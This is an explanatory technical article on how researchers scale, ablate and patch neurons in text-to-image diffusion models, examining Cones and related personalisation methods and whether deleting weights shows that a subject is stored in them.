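# Localising visual and semantic functions in the neurons of text-to-image diffusion models

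## What is a neuron in a text-to-image diffusion model, and how is it scaled or ablated?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over a few dozen passes, each guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image all work this way. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a network, so no diagram shows which part produces a particular dog, Van Gogh's brushwork, the grain of a wooden table or sharpness.

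To find out what a group of components does, researchers weaken, remove or amplify it, generate an image again from the same prompt and starting noise, and compare the two images. Anything they edit as one piece is a *unit*, whether it is a single number or a large block of the network. The meaning of the comparison depends on exactly what they changed and how they judged the result, and the literature is imprecise about both. For example, the word "neuron" has at least four meanings.

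### One prompt from start to finish

A text encoder, itself a neural network, splits a prompt such as "a dog in a forest" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion is based on. The encoder in the paper's text-to-image model has 77 token positions and produces a vector of 1,280 numbers for each one.

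The image side does not work on pixels. A separately trained autoencoder squeezes a 256 × 256 colour image, 196,608 numbers, into a *latent*: a grid of 32 × 32 positions with 4 numbers each, 4,096 in all. For training, the clean latent z₀ gets a dose of Gaussian noise ε,

$$z_t = a_t z_0 + s_t\,\epsilon,$$

where the step t fixes how much signal (a) and how much noise (s) go into the mixture. The network receives the noisy latent, the step and the encoded prompt c, and training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² of its guess at the noise.

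To generate an image, the sampler reverses this process. It draws a latent of pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and feeds the result back into the network. After the last denoising step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called flow matching. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one notation for both kinds of model. In flow matching, a_t = 1 − s_t and the network predicts a velocity (the difference between noise and clean latent), whereas the older models predict the noise. The loop is the same, and most papers still call these diffusion models.

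The same weights run at every denoising step, so a neuron takes a new set of values each time. Editing a neuron at the first step alters the latent that all later steps receive, so a small early edit can lead to a quite different picture.

### Two predictions at every step

Each denoising step normally involves two runs of the network. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network for both. During training they randomly swapped the condition (a class label in their case, a prompt in later models) for a null token, so that the network also learned to denoise without instructions. When sampling, they combined the two predictions:

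$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

This pushes the prompted prediction further away from the unprompted one. A larger w improves individual images but reduces variety. Conventions differ between papers. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) uses a scale γ = 1 + w, where 0 means unprompted, 1 means prompted and anything above 1 amplifies the difference.

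An experimenter can edit a neuron in the prompted run, the unprompted run or both, and this choice affects the size and direction of the change in the combined prediction. If, within one step, the edit shifts the prompted prediction by δ₁ and the unprompted one by δ₂, the combined prediction moves by γδ₁ − (γ − 1)δ₂. With γ = 7.5, an edit that shifts both predictions by the same δ moves the result by δ. The same edit moves the result by 7.5δ if made only in the prompted run, and by −6.5δ if made only in the unprompted run. A neuron that has nothing to do with text can therefore appear to have a large effect if only one run is edited. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) altered the inputs of the prompted run only. An edit to the weights affects both runs, because they share one network.

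Changing the guidance scale alone also changes the image. In tests of how well images match colour, shape, texture and spatial terms, *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that a higher scale improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's alignment with the prompt but tended to hurt visual fidelity. The colour score was lower at a scale of 10 than at 7. Comparisons of images before and after a neuron is scaled or ablated therefore have to hold the guidance scale fixed, and a result at one guidance scale may not carry over to another.

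### Inside a U-Net block

In Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, the noise predictor is a U-Net, a stack of layers that shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it. Its blocks contain four kinds of layer.

A *convolution* slides small filters over the grid. Each filter produces one channel, a map with one number per position. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how information about the current step also enters here, through a normalisation layer whose settings depend on the step.

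*Self-attention* lets image positions read from one another, and *cross-attention* lets them read from the prompt. Both use the same formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In cross-attention, the queries come from the image features, Q = XW_Q, while the keys and values come from the encoded prompt, K = cW_K and V = cW_V. Each image position takes information from the tokens in proportions set by how well its query matches their keys, and the value projection W_V produces that information. A layer does this several times in parallel with smaller matrices, and each copy is called an *attention head*.

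The *feed-forward layer* then treats every position separately. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, write it for the vector z at one position as

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h.$$

Here σ is GEGLU, a gate that splits its input into halves a and b and returns a · GELU(b), where GELU is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. The block adds the result to its running representation. Descriptions differ on the order of the layers. Rombach and colleagues put the feed-forward layer between self-attention and cross-attention, whereas Chavhan and colleagues, writing about Stable Diffusion, list it last. When it comes last, its hidden neurons receive image features that already contain the information from the prompt that cross-attention has added.

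In the narrow sense, a *neuron* is one entry of h, of a query, key or value, or of a layer's output. A convolution channel plays the same role. Attention heads and whole layers are groups of such entries.

Setting one neuron to zero is a different intervention for different kinds of neuron, because the number of values a neuron has per image varies. A hidden feed-forward neuron has a value at every image position each time the model runs. On a 32 × 32 grid, with 50 denoising steps and two runs per step, that makes 1,024 × 50 × 2 = 102,400 values for a single image. A neuron that is a coordinate of the cross-attention values has one value per token for the prompt and one per token for the null prompt, or 154 values with a 77-token encoder. These values are the same at every step, because the prompt encoding does not change during generation and W_V takes no input from the image or the step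 counter.

### Inside an MM-DiT block

Newer models use a transformer instead of a U-Net. *TIDE* (2026) classes most current leading models as multimodal diffusion transformers, or MM-DiTs. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced this design with Stable Diffusion 3. An MM-DiT cuts the latent into 2 × 2 patches, turns each patch into a token, and joins these image tokens with the text tokens in one sequence. Newer models also use larger text encoders. According to *DiTailed* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP and T5 text encoders, while Qwen-Image takes its text representation from a vision-language model.

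Each block has two streams, one for text and one for images, with separate weights. They meet in a joint attention operation. With X_T for the text tokens and X_I for the image tokens, the queries are

$$Q = \text{Concat}(X_T W_Q^{T},\; X_I W_Q^{I}),$$

and the keys and values follow the same pattern. The attention formula is unchanged. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides the resulting table of attention weights into four parts: image-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-image and text-to-text. Since one softmax covers all the keys, text and image compete for the same attention, and an edit that strengthens one weakens the other.

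After attention the tokens go back to their own streams. For either stream, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, give an update of this form, with o for the attention output, P for a projection and LN for layer normalisation:

$$x \leftarrow x + g_1 P o, \qquad x \leftarrow x + g_2\,\text{MLP}\big((1+\gamma)\,\text{LN}(x) + \beta\big)$$

The MLP is the feed-forward layer, and γ is a learned scale unrelated to guidance. The gates g₁ and g₂, the scale γ and the shift β all depend on the denoising step and on a summary vector of the prompt. Doubling a hidden neuron's value therefore has a strong effect at a step where g₂ is large and a weak effect where g₂ is near zero, even if that value is the same at both steps.

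In the Stable Diffusion 3 design, a model's width is proportional to its depth. A network with d blocks has 64·d coordinates per token, four times as many hidden neurons in each MLP, and d attention heads. The 24-block version, with 2 billion parameters, has 1,536 coordinates per token and 6,144 hidden neurons per stream in each block.

Two differences from the U-Net affect what an edit can show. The text tokens take in image information as they pass through the blocks, so after the first block a value neuron in the text stream no longer depends on the prompt alone. FLUX also has a second kind of layer, which Helbling and colleagues describe as running on a single stream. In these layers, the same neuron has values at both text and image positions, and an experimenter has to decide whether to edit all of them.

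### Four things called a neuron

Chavhan and colleagues edit single entries of W₂, which they call "weight neurons", noting that these differ from neurons at the output of a layer. Cones, a method for putting a particular subject into generated images, also works on single weights. Basu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a key or value vector, while language model researchers have long used it for a hidden feed-forward unit. Li and colleagues call a whole linear module a "Unit Neuron", which lets them apply the same procedure to U-Nets and transformers.

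The sizes are not remotely comparable. In a feed-forward layer with 1,280 coordinates and 5,120 hidden units, W₂ is a matrix of 1,280 × 5,120 weights:

| Unit edited | Weights of W₂ that it involves | Who calls it a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | Chavhan and colleagues |
| One hidden unit (a column of W₂) | 1,280 | common in language-model research |
| One output coordinate (a row of W₂) | 5,120 | Basu and colleagues, for keys and values |
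| The whole linear module | 6,553,600 | Li and colleagues |

A claim that "a few neurons" carry a style tells the reader very little until the unit is clear.

A single neuron is often active for several unrelated things, and a single concept often involves many neurons, so some researchers edit learned directions instead of individual neurons. They find these directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small auxiliary network that approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum, x ≈ b + Σ f_j d_j. It is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping few of the strengths f_j non-zero at once. Each direction d_j is an *SAE feature*, and one can scale it like a neuron by adding (α − 1) f_j d_j to x. If a feature has strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), removing it (α = 0) subtracts 1.2 from the first neuron and 1.6 from the third and leaves the second unchanged. SAE features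 often match single concepts more closely than neurons do, but they depend on the autoencoder, which never reconstructs x perfectly and would yield other features if trained with other settings.

### Scaling, ablation and patching

Scaling multiplies a neuron's value by a factor α, h_i ← αh_i, which weakens the neuron if α is below 1 and amplifies it if α is above 1. *Ablation* removes the neuron's contribution. Zero ablation sets α = 0, and mean ablation replaces the value with its average over a set of prompts, h_i ← μ_i.

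Suppose a layer has three neurons with values h = (2, −1, 4), and two inputs of the next layer depend on them:

u₁ = 1·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 0.5·h₃
u₂ = −1·h₁ + 0·h₂ + 1·h₃

Without any edit both come to 2. Now edit the third neuron, whose average over many prompts is 3.

| Edit | h₃ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Amplify, α = 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Weaken, α = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | −2 |
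| Mean ablation | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Set only the weight from h₃ to u₂ to zero | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The neuron's outgoing weights are 0.5 and 1, so every activation edit changes u₁ by half as much as u₂. Edits therefore all move (u₁, u₂) along the same line and differ only in how far they move it.

Zero ablation moves the inputs four times as far as mean ablation here, and much of that change may be unrelated to the prompt. If the neuron's activation is close to 3 for every prompt, it acts as a constant that later layers depend on. Setting it to zero removes that constant and can ruin the image, which could be mistaken for evidence that the neuron is important for dogs. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. In a diffusion model, however, activations at a very noisy step can differ a lot from those near the end. An average over all steps may therefore be a value that never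 occurs at any of them, so it is safer to use a separate average for each step.

The last row of the table shows how a weight edit can differ from an activation edit. Deleting one weight cuts one connection, so u₂ falls while u₁ stays the same. Deleting both outgoing weights of h₃, a whole column of the weight matrix, gives the same result as the zero-ablation row. Mean ablation by editing weights also requires adding 3 × (0.5, 1) to the next layer's bias.

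Scaling a neuron's incoming weights is not equivalent to scaling its activation, because those weights act before the non-linearity. For example, a GEGLU neuron with a = 2 and b = 2 has the value 2 × GELU(2) ≈ 3.91. Halving the activation gives 1.95, but halving all the incoming weights makes a and b both 1, which gives about 0.84. Similarly, zeroing a coordinate of the values in attention changes the content that image positions receive, while zeroing a coordinate of the keys changes the scores inside the softmax and therefore which tokens those positions attend to.

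A weight edit applies to every prompt, step, position and guidance run, but an experimenter can restrict an activation edit, for example to the first ten steps or to the positions where a dog appears.

*Activation patching* replaces a unit's activation in one run with its activation from another. Basu and colleagues use a version called causal tracing, in which they corrupt the input so that the picture loses its content, then restore the clean activation of one layer and check whether the content comes back. With this method they found a single location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but no such location in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. They therefore added a more direct test. They give a few cross-attention layers a different prompt (for instance, "a painting") while the others keep "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and check whether the style disappears.

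A layer's activation may be enough to restore content in a damaged run even if an intact run doesn't need that layer to produce it. To show that the intact run needs the layer, one has to disable it and see the content disappear. Basu and colleagues found several layers in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that could each restore an object independently, so a successful restoration does not predict what happens when one of those layers is disabled.

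### Judging the picture

An edit to the dog picture can succeed or fail in at least three ways, which no single score can distinguish. The dog may disappear while the forest stays sharp, which is a change in *subject content*. The dog may remain but have fur that looks like moulded plastic, which is a change in *texture*. Or the whole image may become blurred or distorted, which is a loss of *visual quality*.

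For visual quality the standard number is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A vision network turns a set of generated images and a set of real ones into feature vectors, and FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better. The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the same kind of features without assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution, and its standard estimate is unbiased, which makes it the better choice for small samples. Both metrics evaluate sets of images, not individual ones. Chavhan and colleagues compute FID on captions unrelated to the concept they remove. This is a sensible check for *collateral damage* (changes that the edit was not meant to cause), but losing only the ability to generate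 dogs would barely change a score computed over 30,000 assorted captions. FID values from different papers are not safe to compare, because they also depend on the software and the network used to extract features. Rombach and colleagues got 2.95 from one script and 3.0 from another for the same model, and the Stable Diffusion 3 paper computes FID on the features of a different network.

The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and images similar vectors. The score is the similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's. A drop can mean that the image is ruined, although researchers often read it as proof that a subject or style has gone. A rise doesn't guarantee quality either. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* compared training recipes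 on ImageNet. The recipe with the best CLIP score (0.256) had an FID of 80.41, while another with nearly the same CLIP score (0.253) had a better FID of 44.39.

Classifiers and object detectors provide a narrower test. Li and colleagues define an erasure rate as the share of images in which a detector fails to find the target concept. A model that produced only unrecognisable grey images would therefore score 100%. For attacks that try to bring an erased concept back, they also require the image to fit the prompt, because an image can fool the detector without showing the concept. Detector benchmarks for prompts with several parts, such as GenEval, report separate scores for single objects, pairs, counts, colours and positions. These are useful because the overall score can hide a decline in one category. When the Stable Diffusion 3 team changed the captions used in training, GenEval's overall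 score rose from 43.27 to 49.78, but success on single objects fell from 95.00% to 93.75%.

Perceptual distances compare two images, usually made from the same noise with and without the edit. LPIPS adds up differences between the features that a vision network computes at corresponding places, so it picks up fine surface changes but also rises when a dog has only moved. DreamSim, tuned on human judgements of similarity, gives more weight to layout and content. Both measure how much changed but not what changed, so a large distance could mean that the subject vanished or that the background is new.

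Texture is the hardest of the three to isolate. The usual approach is to put a texture word in the prompt and have a question-answering model check the image for it. *STEDiff* (2026) reports such scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5: 0.47 for colour, 0.43 for texture and 0.39 for shape. Shape is weakest on this check, but texture is weakest on a human-preference score for the same categories, at −0.69 against −0.48 for shape. The scales differ, so the size of the gap means little, but the reversed order suggests that the two scores measure different things. The question-answering check also covers only textures named in the prompt, so it would miss an edit that removes the grain from a table the prompt simply calls "a table".

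People can notice all of this if asked. Basu and colleagues showed five evaluators 132 pairs of images and asked whether the target attribute had changed, and 92.58% of the judgements were yes. This is good evidence that the attribute changed, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the image stayed the same. In Rombach and colleagues' human study of upscaling and filling in missing regions, viewers saw the images for three seconds before choosing the better one. That is long enough to prefer the sharper image, but probably too short to notice that the bark on the trees has changed.

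## How can shrinking a few weights make a particular subject appear?

A prompt can make Stable Diffusion draw a cat, but not a particular user's own cat. Customisation methods adapt the model to three to five photographs of the subject and tie the subject to an invented word, usually written V*, so that "a V* cat on a beach" produces that cat. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 solely by zeroing about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers. They called each zeroed weight a *concept neuron*, after cells in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one particular concept.

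### A test for one weight

The search starts from a loss that measures how badly the model reproduces the subject:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sub}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pr}}$$

For the first term, Liu and colleagues add noise to the reference photographs, give the model the prompt "A V* cat", and take the squared error of its reconstruction. The second term is the same error on pictures of other cats. It penalises changes that would make every generated cat look like the one in the reference photographs.

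Liu and colleagues searched only the key and value weights of attention layers because of an earlier result. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion on pictures of a new concept. The cross-attention layers changed most relative to their size, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. In those layers only the key and value matrices take text as input, so Kumari and colleagues' method, Custom Diffusion, trains just those matrices and one new token. The one layer that Cones shows in detail is named attn1, which means self-attention in the Diffusers software library, so Liu and colleagues may have searched self-attention layers too.

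Take one weight θ and write g for the gradient ∂L/∂θ. For a small change Δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + g\,\Delta.$$

Shrinking the weight by a fraction s means Δ = −sθ, so the loss changes by about −sθg. It falls exactly when

$$\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} > 0,$$

and this is the criterion for a concept neuron. Liu and colleagues make the fraction itself proportional to the product, s = ρθg with a small step ρ. The weight then becomes αθ, with

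$$\alpha = 1 - \rho\,\theta g, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\alpha\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \rho\,\theta^2 g^2.$$

With θ = 2, g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the product θg is 1 and α is 0.9. The weight falls to 1.8 and the loss falls by about 0.1 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.1. A weight of −2 with the same gradient fails the test because its product is −1, so shrinking it would raise the loss. Enlarging it to −2.2 would lower the loss, but Liu and colleagues leave enlargement out because it has no upper limit, whereas shrinking stops at zero.

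They state as a theorem that a weight is a concept neuron if and only if the product of the weight and its gradient is positive. This is more a definition than a finding. On its own it is a loose definition, because half of all weights would meet it if the signs of weights and gradients were unrelated.

The test also relies on an expansion that holds for small changes, whereas the final edit removes the weight altogether. Suppose the loss has curvature h, so that a change Δ adds ½hΔ² to the first-order term. Taking the weight in the example from 2 to 0 then changes the loss by −1 + 2h. The loss falls by 0.5 if h = 0.25 but rises by 1 if h = 1, even though the starting gradient is the same.

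### From the test to a mask

Liu and colleagues therefore evaluate the product several times while the weights move. The algorithm handles all the candidate weights in parallel:

1. Start from the pretrained weights, θ¹ = θ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights θᵏ and record the product θᵏ · ∇L(θᵏ) for each weight.
3. Update every weight: θᵏ⁺¹ = θᵏ · (1 − ρ θᵏ · ∇L(θᵏ)).
4. Repeat until there are K products per weight, and add them up to get a score M_p.
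5. Build a mask with 0 where M_p exceeds a threshold τ and 1 everywhere else.
6. Multiply the original weights by the mask.

The threshold makes the selection sparse. The algorithm also takes shorter steps where the product is close to zero, so it samples more densely where a weight's sign is uncertain. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the selection more cautious.

In practice they use a shortcut. They attach a multiplier ξ to each weight, start all the multipliers at 1, and train them by gradient descent on the loss for 1,000 steps while the weights themselves stay fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient for a multiplier is the weight times the weight's own gradient, which is the product from the criterion. After training,

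$$M_p = \frac{1-\xi}{\rho},$$

so a weight goes to zero if its multiplier has dropped below 1 − ρτ. In the example above, one step takes ξ from 1 to 0.9, which gives a score of 1.

The paper's justification for this shortcut assumes that the multipliers stay close to 1. The ranking therefore reflects the effect of shrinking weights slightly, but the method then sets the top-ranked weights to zero. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the subject will appear correctly after such a large change, so the evidence that it does comes from the generated images.

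### Why deletion produces the subject

Shrinking a few weights can make a subject appear because the Cones criterion picks weights whose presence keeps the reconstruction error high. These weights are more like obstacles to the subject than carriers of it. Researchers who instead select neurons by comparing activations with and without a concept, such as a cat, aim for the opposite effect, in which removing the neurons removes the cat.

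Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of a value vector is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 2, −1 and 1, and that the encoding of V* is (1, 1, 1). The coordinate is then 2, but suppose that producing the subject requires 3. The squared error is 1 and its gradient is −2 for each weight, so the products θg are −4, 2 and −2. The criterion selects only the weight −1, and deleting it gives 3, a value that was not stored anywhere in these weights. The deletion doesn't affect a word with the encoding (2, 0, 1), which gets 5 both before and after.

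In the real model, Liu and colleagues looked at the attention map for V*, which shows how strongly each image position draws on that word. After the deletion, the outline of the subject appeared in the map, and the subject then appeared in the picture. They also tried gentler versions of the edit, in which they trained the selected weights at 32-bit precision, at 16-bit precision, or with only four allowed values. The pictures looked about as good in every case. They took this as a sign that the selected weights control the subject robustly. It does suggest that the exact values matter little once the set of weights is chosen.

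### Several subjects in one picture

Liu and colleagues put two subjects into one picture by deleting both subjects' sets of weights. When they deleted the sets for a particular cat and a particular wooden pot, the model drew the two together without further training. Custom Diffusion can also merge separately learned subjects without retraining, but its results look worse in the side-by-side pictures in *Cones*. For up to four subjects, Liu and colleagues add a refinement step in which they sum the losses of all the subjects and run the search again within the combined set.

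They explain this additivity by saying that the sets are well separated. In one value layer, the cat and the pot shared only 2.42% of their concept neurons. But sparse sets overlap very little even by chance. If the two subjects' sets were each a random 1.3% of a layer, only about 1.3% of either set would fall in the other. The share in that particular layer may differ from the average, but the observed overlap looks no lower than chance. They also searched for both subjects jointly from scratch. The resulting set performed similarly to the combined set but shared just 53.27% of its neurons with it, an early hint that the selected set may not be unique.

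The main comparison used 50 images for each of 20 prompts per group of subjects. Text alignment is the CLIP score between the output and the prompt without V*, and image alignment is the CLIP score between the output and the reference photographs. The baselines include Textual Inversion, which learns only an embedding for a new word, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the whole diffusion model.

| Method | One subject: text / image | Four subjects: text / image | Storage for one subject |
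|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.312 / 0.744 | 0.219 / 0.553 | not given |
| DreamBooth | 0.344 / 0.731 | 0.238 / 0.597 | 3.3 GB |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.352 / 0.722 | 0.269 / 0.632 | 72 MB |
| Cones | 0.361 / 0.725 | 0.285 / 0.653 | 1.43 MB |

Cones has the best text alignment throughout, and the best image alignment when there is more than one subject. In a study with 50 annotators, it won the most votes in every category except image similarity for a single subject. Some margins were small. With four subjects, Cones received 35.33% of the votes on image similarity and Custom Diffusion received 34.17%. The annotators saw only the best two of 50 images per prompt and method, so the votes are weak evidence of how often each method works.

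Deleting weights saves storage because it requires only a list of positions, with no new values. Liu and colleagues report a saving of more than 90% compared with Custom Diffusion. For four subjects, the list is 7.75 MB and covers about 7% of the weights, so the saving is slightly less than 90%.

*Cones 2* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives a better idea of the success rate. The team retested Cones on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked 25 people whether each image contained the customised subjects. Participants said yes 69.60% of the time for single subjects but only 28.75% of the time for four. The team's new method reached 59.08% with four subjects, helped by user-supplied boxes marking where each subject should go. Cones had particular trouble with similar subjects, such as two different dogs, whose features it tended to mix up.

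### Did the mask find the subject or create it?

Liu and colleagues wanted to learn how a diffusion model "memorizes subjects in its parameter space". They think the model has a small cluster of weights for each subject, and that the gradient test finds it. As evidence, they can cite the sparsity of the clusters, the outline in the attention map, the insensitivity to precision and the way that clusters combine. Random changes to 1.3% of the weights would also be unlikely to produce a recognisable teddy bear.

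However, the mask is trained for 1,000 steps on photographs of the subject. Cones may instead be a compact form of fine-tuning, in which the information about the cat comes from the photographs and ends up in the choice of weights to delete. Kumari and colleagues note that personal subjects of this kind are "unseen during large-scale model training". If the model never saw this cat, it has no stored copy to locate.

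A mask can hold far more information than is needed to describe one cat. If each position in the list takes four bytes, a 1.43 MB list identifies about 360,000 weights out of some 27 million. The choice of which weights to include can encode up to roughly 340 kilobytes of information.

Masks can also adapt other kinds of networks to new tasks. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze an image classifier and trained on/off masks over its weights for each new task, together with a new output layer. As in Cones, the gradient for each mask entry is the weight times the weight's gradient. The masked network had error rates of 20.99% on bird species and 22.70% on human sketches, against 21.30% and 23.54% for networks fine-tuned separately on each task. Training only the output layer gave an error rate of 58.53% on sketches. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained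 Language Models* (2020) applies the same idea to text models and describes the mask as selecting the parameters that matter for the task, similar to how Liu and colleagues describe theirs.

Masking can work even on an untrained network. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that a well-chosen mask raises such a network's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits far above chance, and argues that for some ways of choosing the mask, masking is a kind of training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues left a large image classifier at its random starting weights, learned a score for each weight, and kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. This subnetwork was as accurate on ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark, as a larger network trained in the ordinary way. Since the weights were random, any information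 the subnetwork held about dogs or teapots came from the choice of which weights to keep.

These were classifiers, and their masks could remove a much larger share of the weights than Cones does, so they show what a mask *can* do, not what happened inside Stable Diffusion. But they weaken the inference that because deleting certain weights produces the subject, the subject was located in those weights. Work on language models raises the same doubt. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which optimised edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show that the location is necessary for the result.

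The best evidence on whether Cones needs to delete weights comes from its sequel, *Cones 2*, which leaves every weight of the U-Net unchanged. To add a particular dog, for example, *Cones 2* fine-tunes a copy of the text encoder on that dog, penalising changes to the encoding of any word other than "dog". It averages the resulting shift in the encoding of "dog" over 1,000 sentences, then adds this 4.8 KB vector to the original encoding to generate that dog. For single subjects, *Cones 2* scores practically the same as Cones, with 0.330 against 0.331 for text alignment and 0.725 against 0.722 for image alignment. So the same sort of subject can be introduced by changing a word's encoding, without deleting any weights.

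The two readings are partly compatible. The pretrained model must already represent ginger fur, whiskers and glazed clay, because a mask can only rearrange what is there. Additivity doesn't show which reading is right, since small edits to mostly different weights would interfere little whether they uncovered stored subjects or installed new ones. A better test would fit masks of the same size to other layers, or to a random subset of candidate weights, and check whether the subject still appears. Liu and colleagues compare Cones with other customisation methods, which tests its practical performance but not whether the subjects were already stored. On the evidence so far, compact fine-tuning is the safer description.

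### Separating general neurons from concept neurons

A selected weight may also have nothing to do with the subject in particular, because the model needs it for any picture at all. Cones deals with this only indirectly, through the loss term for other members of the category. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, tackle it head-on in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They want to teach one model a growing series of subjects, styles and scenes without it forgetting the earlier ones. Their neurons are again single weights, in the key and value matrices of cross-attention, but the selection involves no gradients. They write a caption for each reference image with a captioning model, encode it as c, and score every weight by its size times the strength of its input:

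$$S = |W| \cdot \lVert c \rVert_2$$

The norm runs over the caption's tokens and gives one number per coordinate of the encoding. If a row has weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the input norms are 1, 4 and 2, the scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The second weight scores highest even though the first is larger in magnitude. The method keeps the highest-scoring 30% of weights in each row.

From these selections they build three masks:

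- The *base mask* contains the weights selected for every reference image of the concept.
- The *general mask* contains the weights selected for every one of 20 unrelated calibration prompts.
- The *concept mask* is the base mask minus the general mask.

The general mask contained about 53% of the base neurons, which came up every time as Liao and colleagues added more and more varied prompts. They conclude that these neurons serve image generation as a whole. Without subtracting this mask, more than half of the neurons identified for a dog would also have been identified for a beach or a teapot, so methods that look at one concept at a time could seriously overcount the neurons specific to it.

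But the formula produces some of this overlap. The factor |W| is the same for every prompt, so a very large weight will tend to make the top 30% whatever the prompt. "General" here means that a weight scores highly for every prompt. Liao and colleagues keep these weights frozen, but showing that image quality depends on them would require ablating them and looking at the resulting images. The photographs also affect the selection only through their captions, so two dogs with the same caption would get the same base mask, and the differences in their appearance would have to come from the training that follows.

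The subtraction leaves about 5% of the key and value weights, or 0.13% of the model's parameters. Liao and colleagues fine-tune these weights instead of deleting them, and also train a new token for the concept. If a weight also belongs to an earlier concept, a penalty pulls it towards both its most recent value and its original pretrained value.

The penalty is needed because the concept neurons still overlap considerably. For an average pair of concepts, 24% of the weights that appear in either mask appear in both, compared with about 3% for random masks of this size. Across all seven concepts in a set, the shared portion drops to 2%. In another test, Liao and colleagues took a prompt of five adjective-noun pairs and replaced one word at a time. The selections diverged further with each replacement, which confirms that they depend on the wording.

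They tested the method on three sets of seven concepts. It had the highest text alignment scores, with 76.95 on single concepts and 79.22 on several at once. Mix-of-Show, which trains a small add-on for each concept and merges them later, scored 75.75 and 70.62. On image alignment for single concepts, Mix-of-Show was slightly ahead, at 75.86 against 74.88. The scores use the best of 50 images for each prompt, so, like the votes for Cones, they reflect good cases.

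Liao and colleagues also ran a random control, fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen weights with the same penalty:

| Weights fine-tuned | One concept: image / text | Several concepts: image / text |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with penalty | 73.15 / 73.30 | 65.05 / 72.92 |
| Concept neurons, no penalty | 73.06 / 74.65 | 66.89 / 77.02 |
| Concept neurons, with penalty | 74.88 / 76.95 | 67.21 / 79.22 |

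Selecting the weights does help, most clearly with text alignment for several concepts, where it adds 6.3 points. Liao and colleagues report that images from the random version are visibly worse and fail to capture the subjects properly. Still, on image alignment for single concepts, the random weights score within 1.7 points of the selected ones and beat Custom Diffusion, which scored 67.88 in the same tests. CLIP similarity is only a rough measure of whether an image shows the right subject, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. Even so, if a random set of weights can learn a subject this well, a selected set's ability to learn it is weak evidence that the subject is localised in those weights.

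## What happens to styles and objects when neurons are silenced or amplified?

Unlike Cones, most methods for locating styles and objects look for neurons whose silencing makes the style or object disappear. Researchers run the model on prompts that contain the concept and on similar prompts that don't, then score each neuron by how much its activations differ between the two sets. They then silence the highest-scoring neurons. If Van Gogh's brushwork vanishes but the house in the picture stays, those neurons are candidates for carrying the style.

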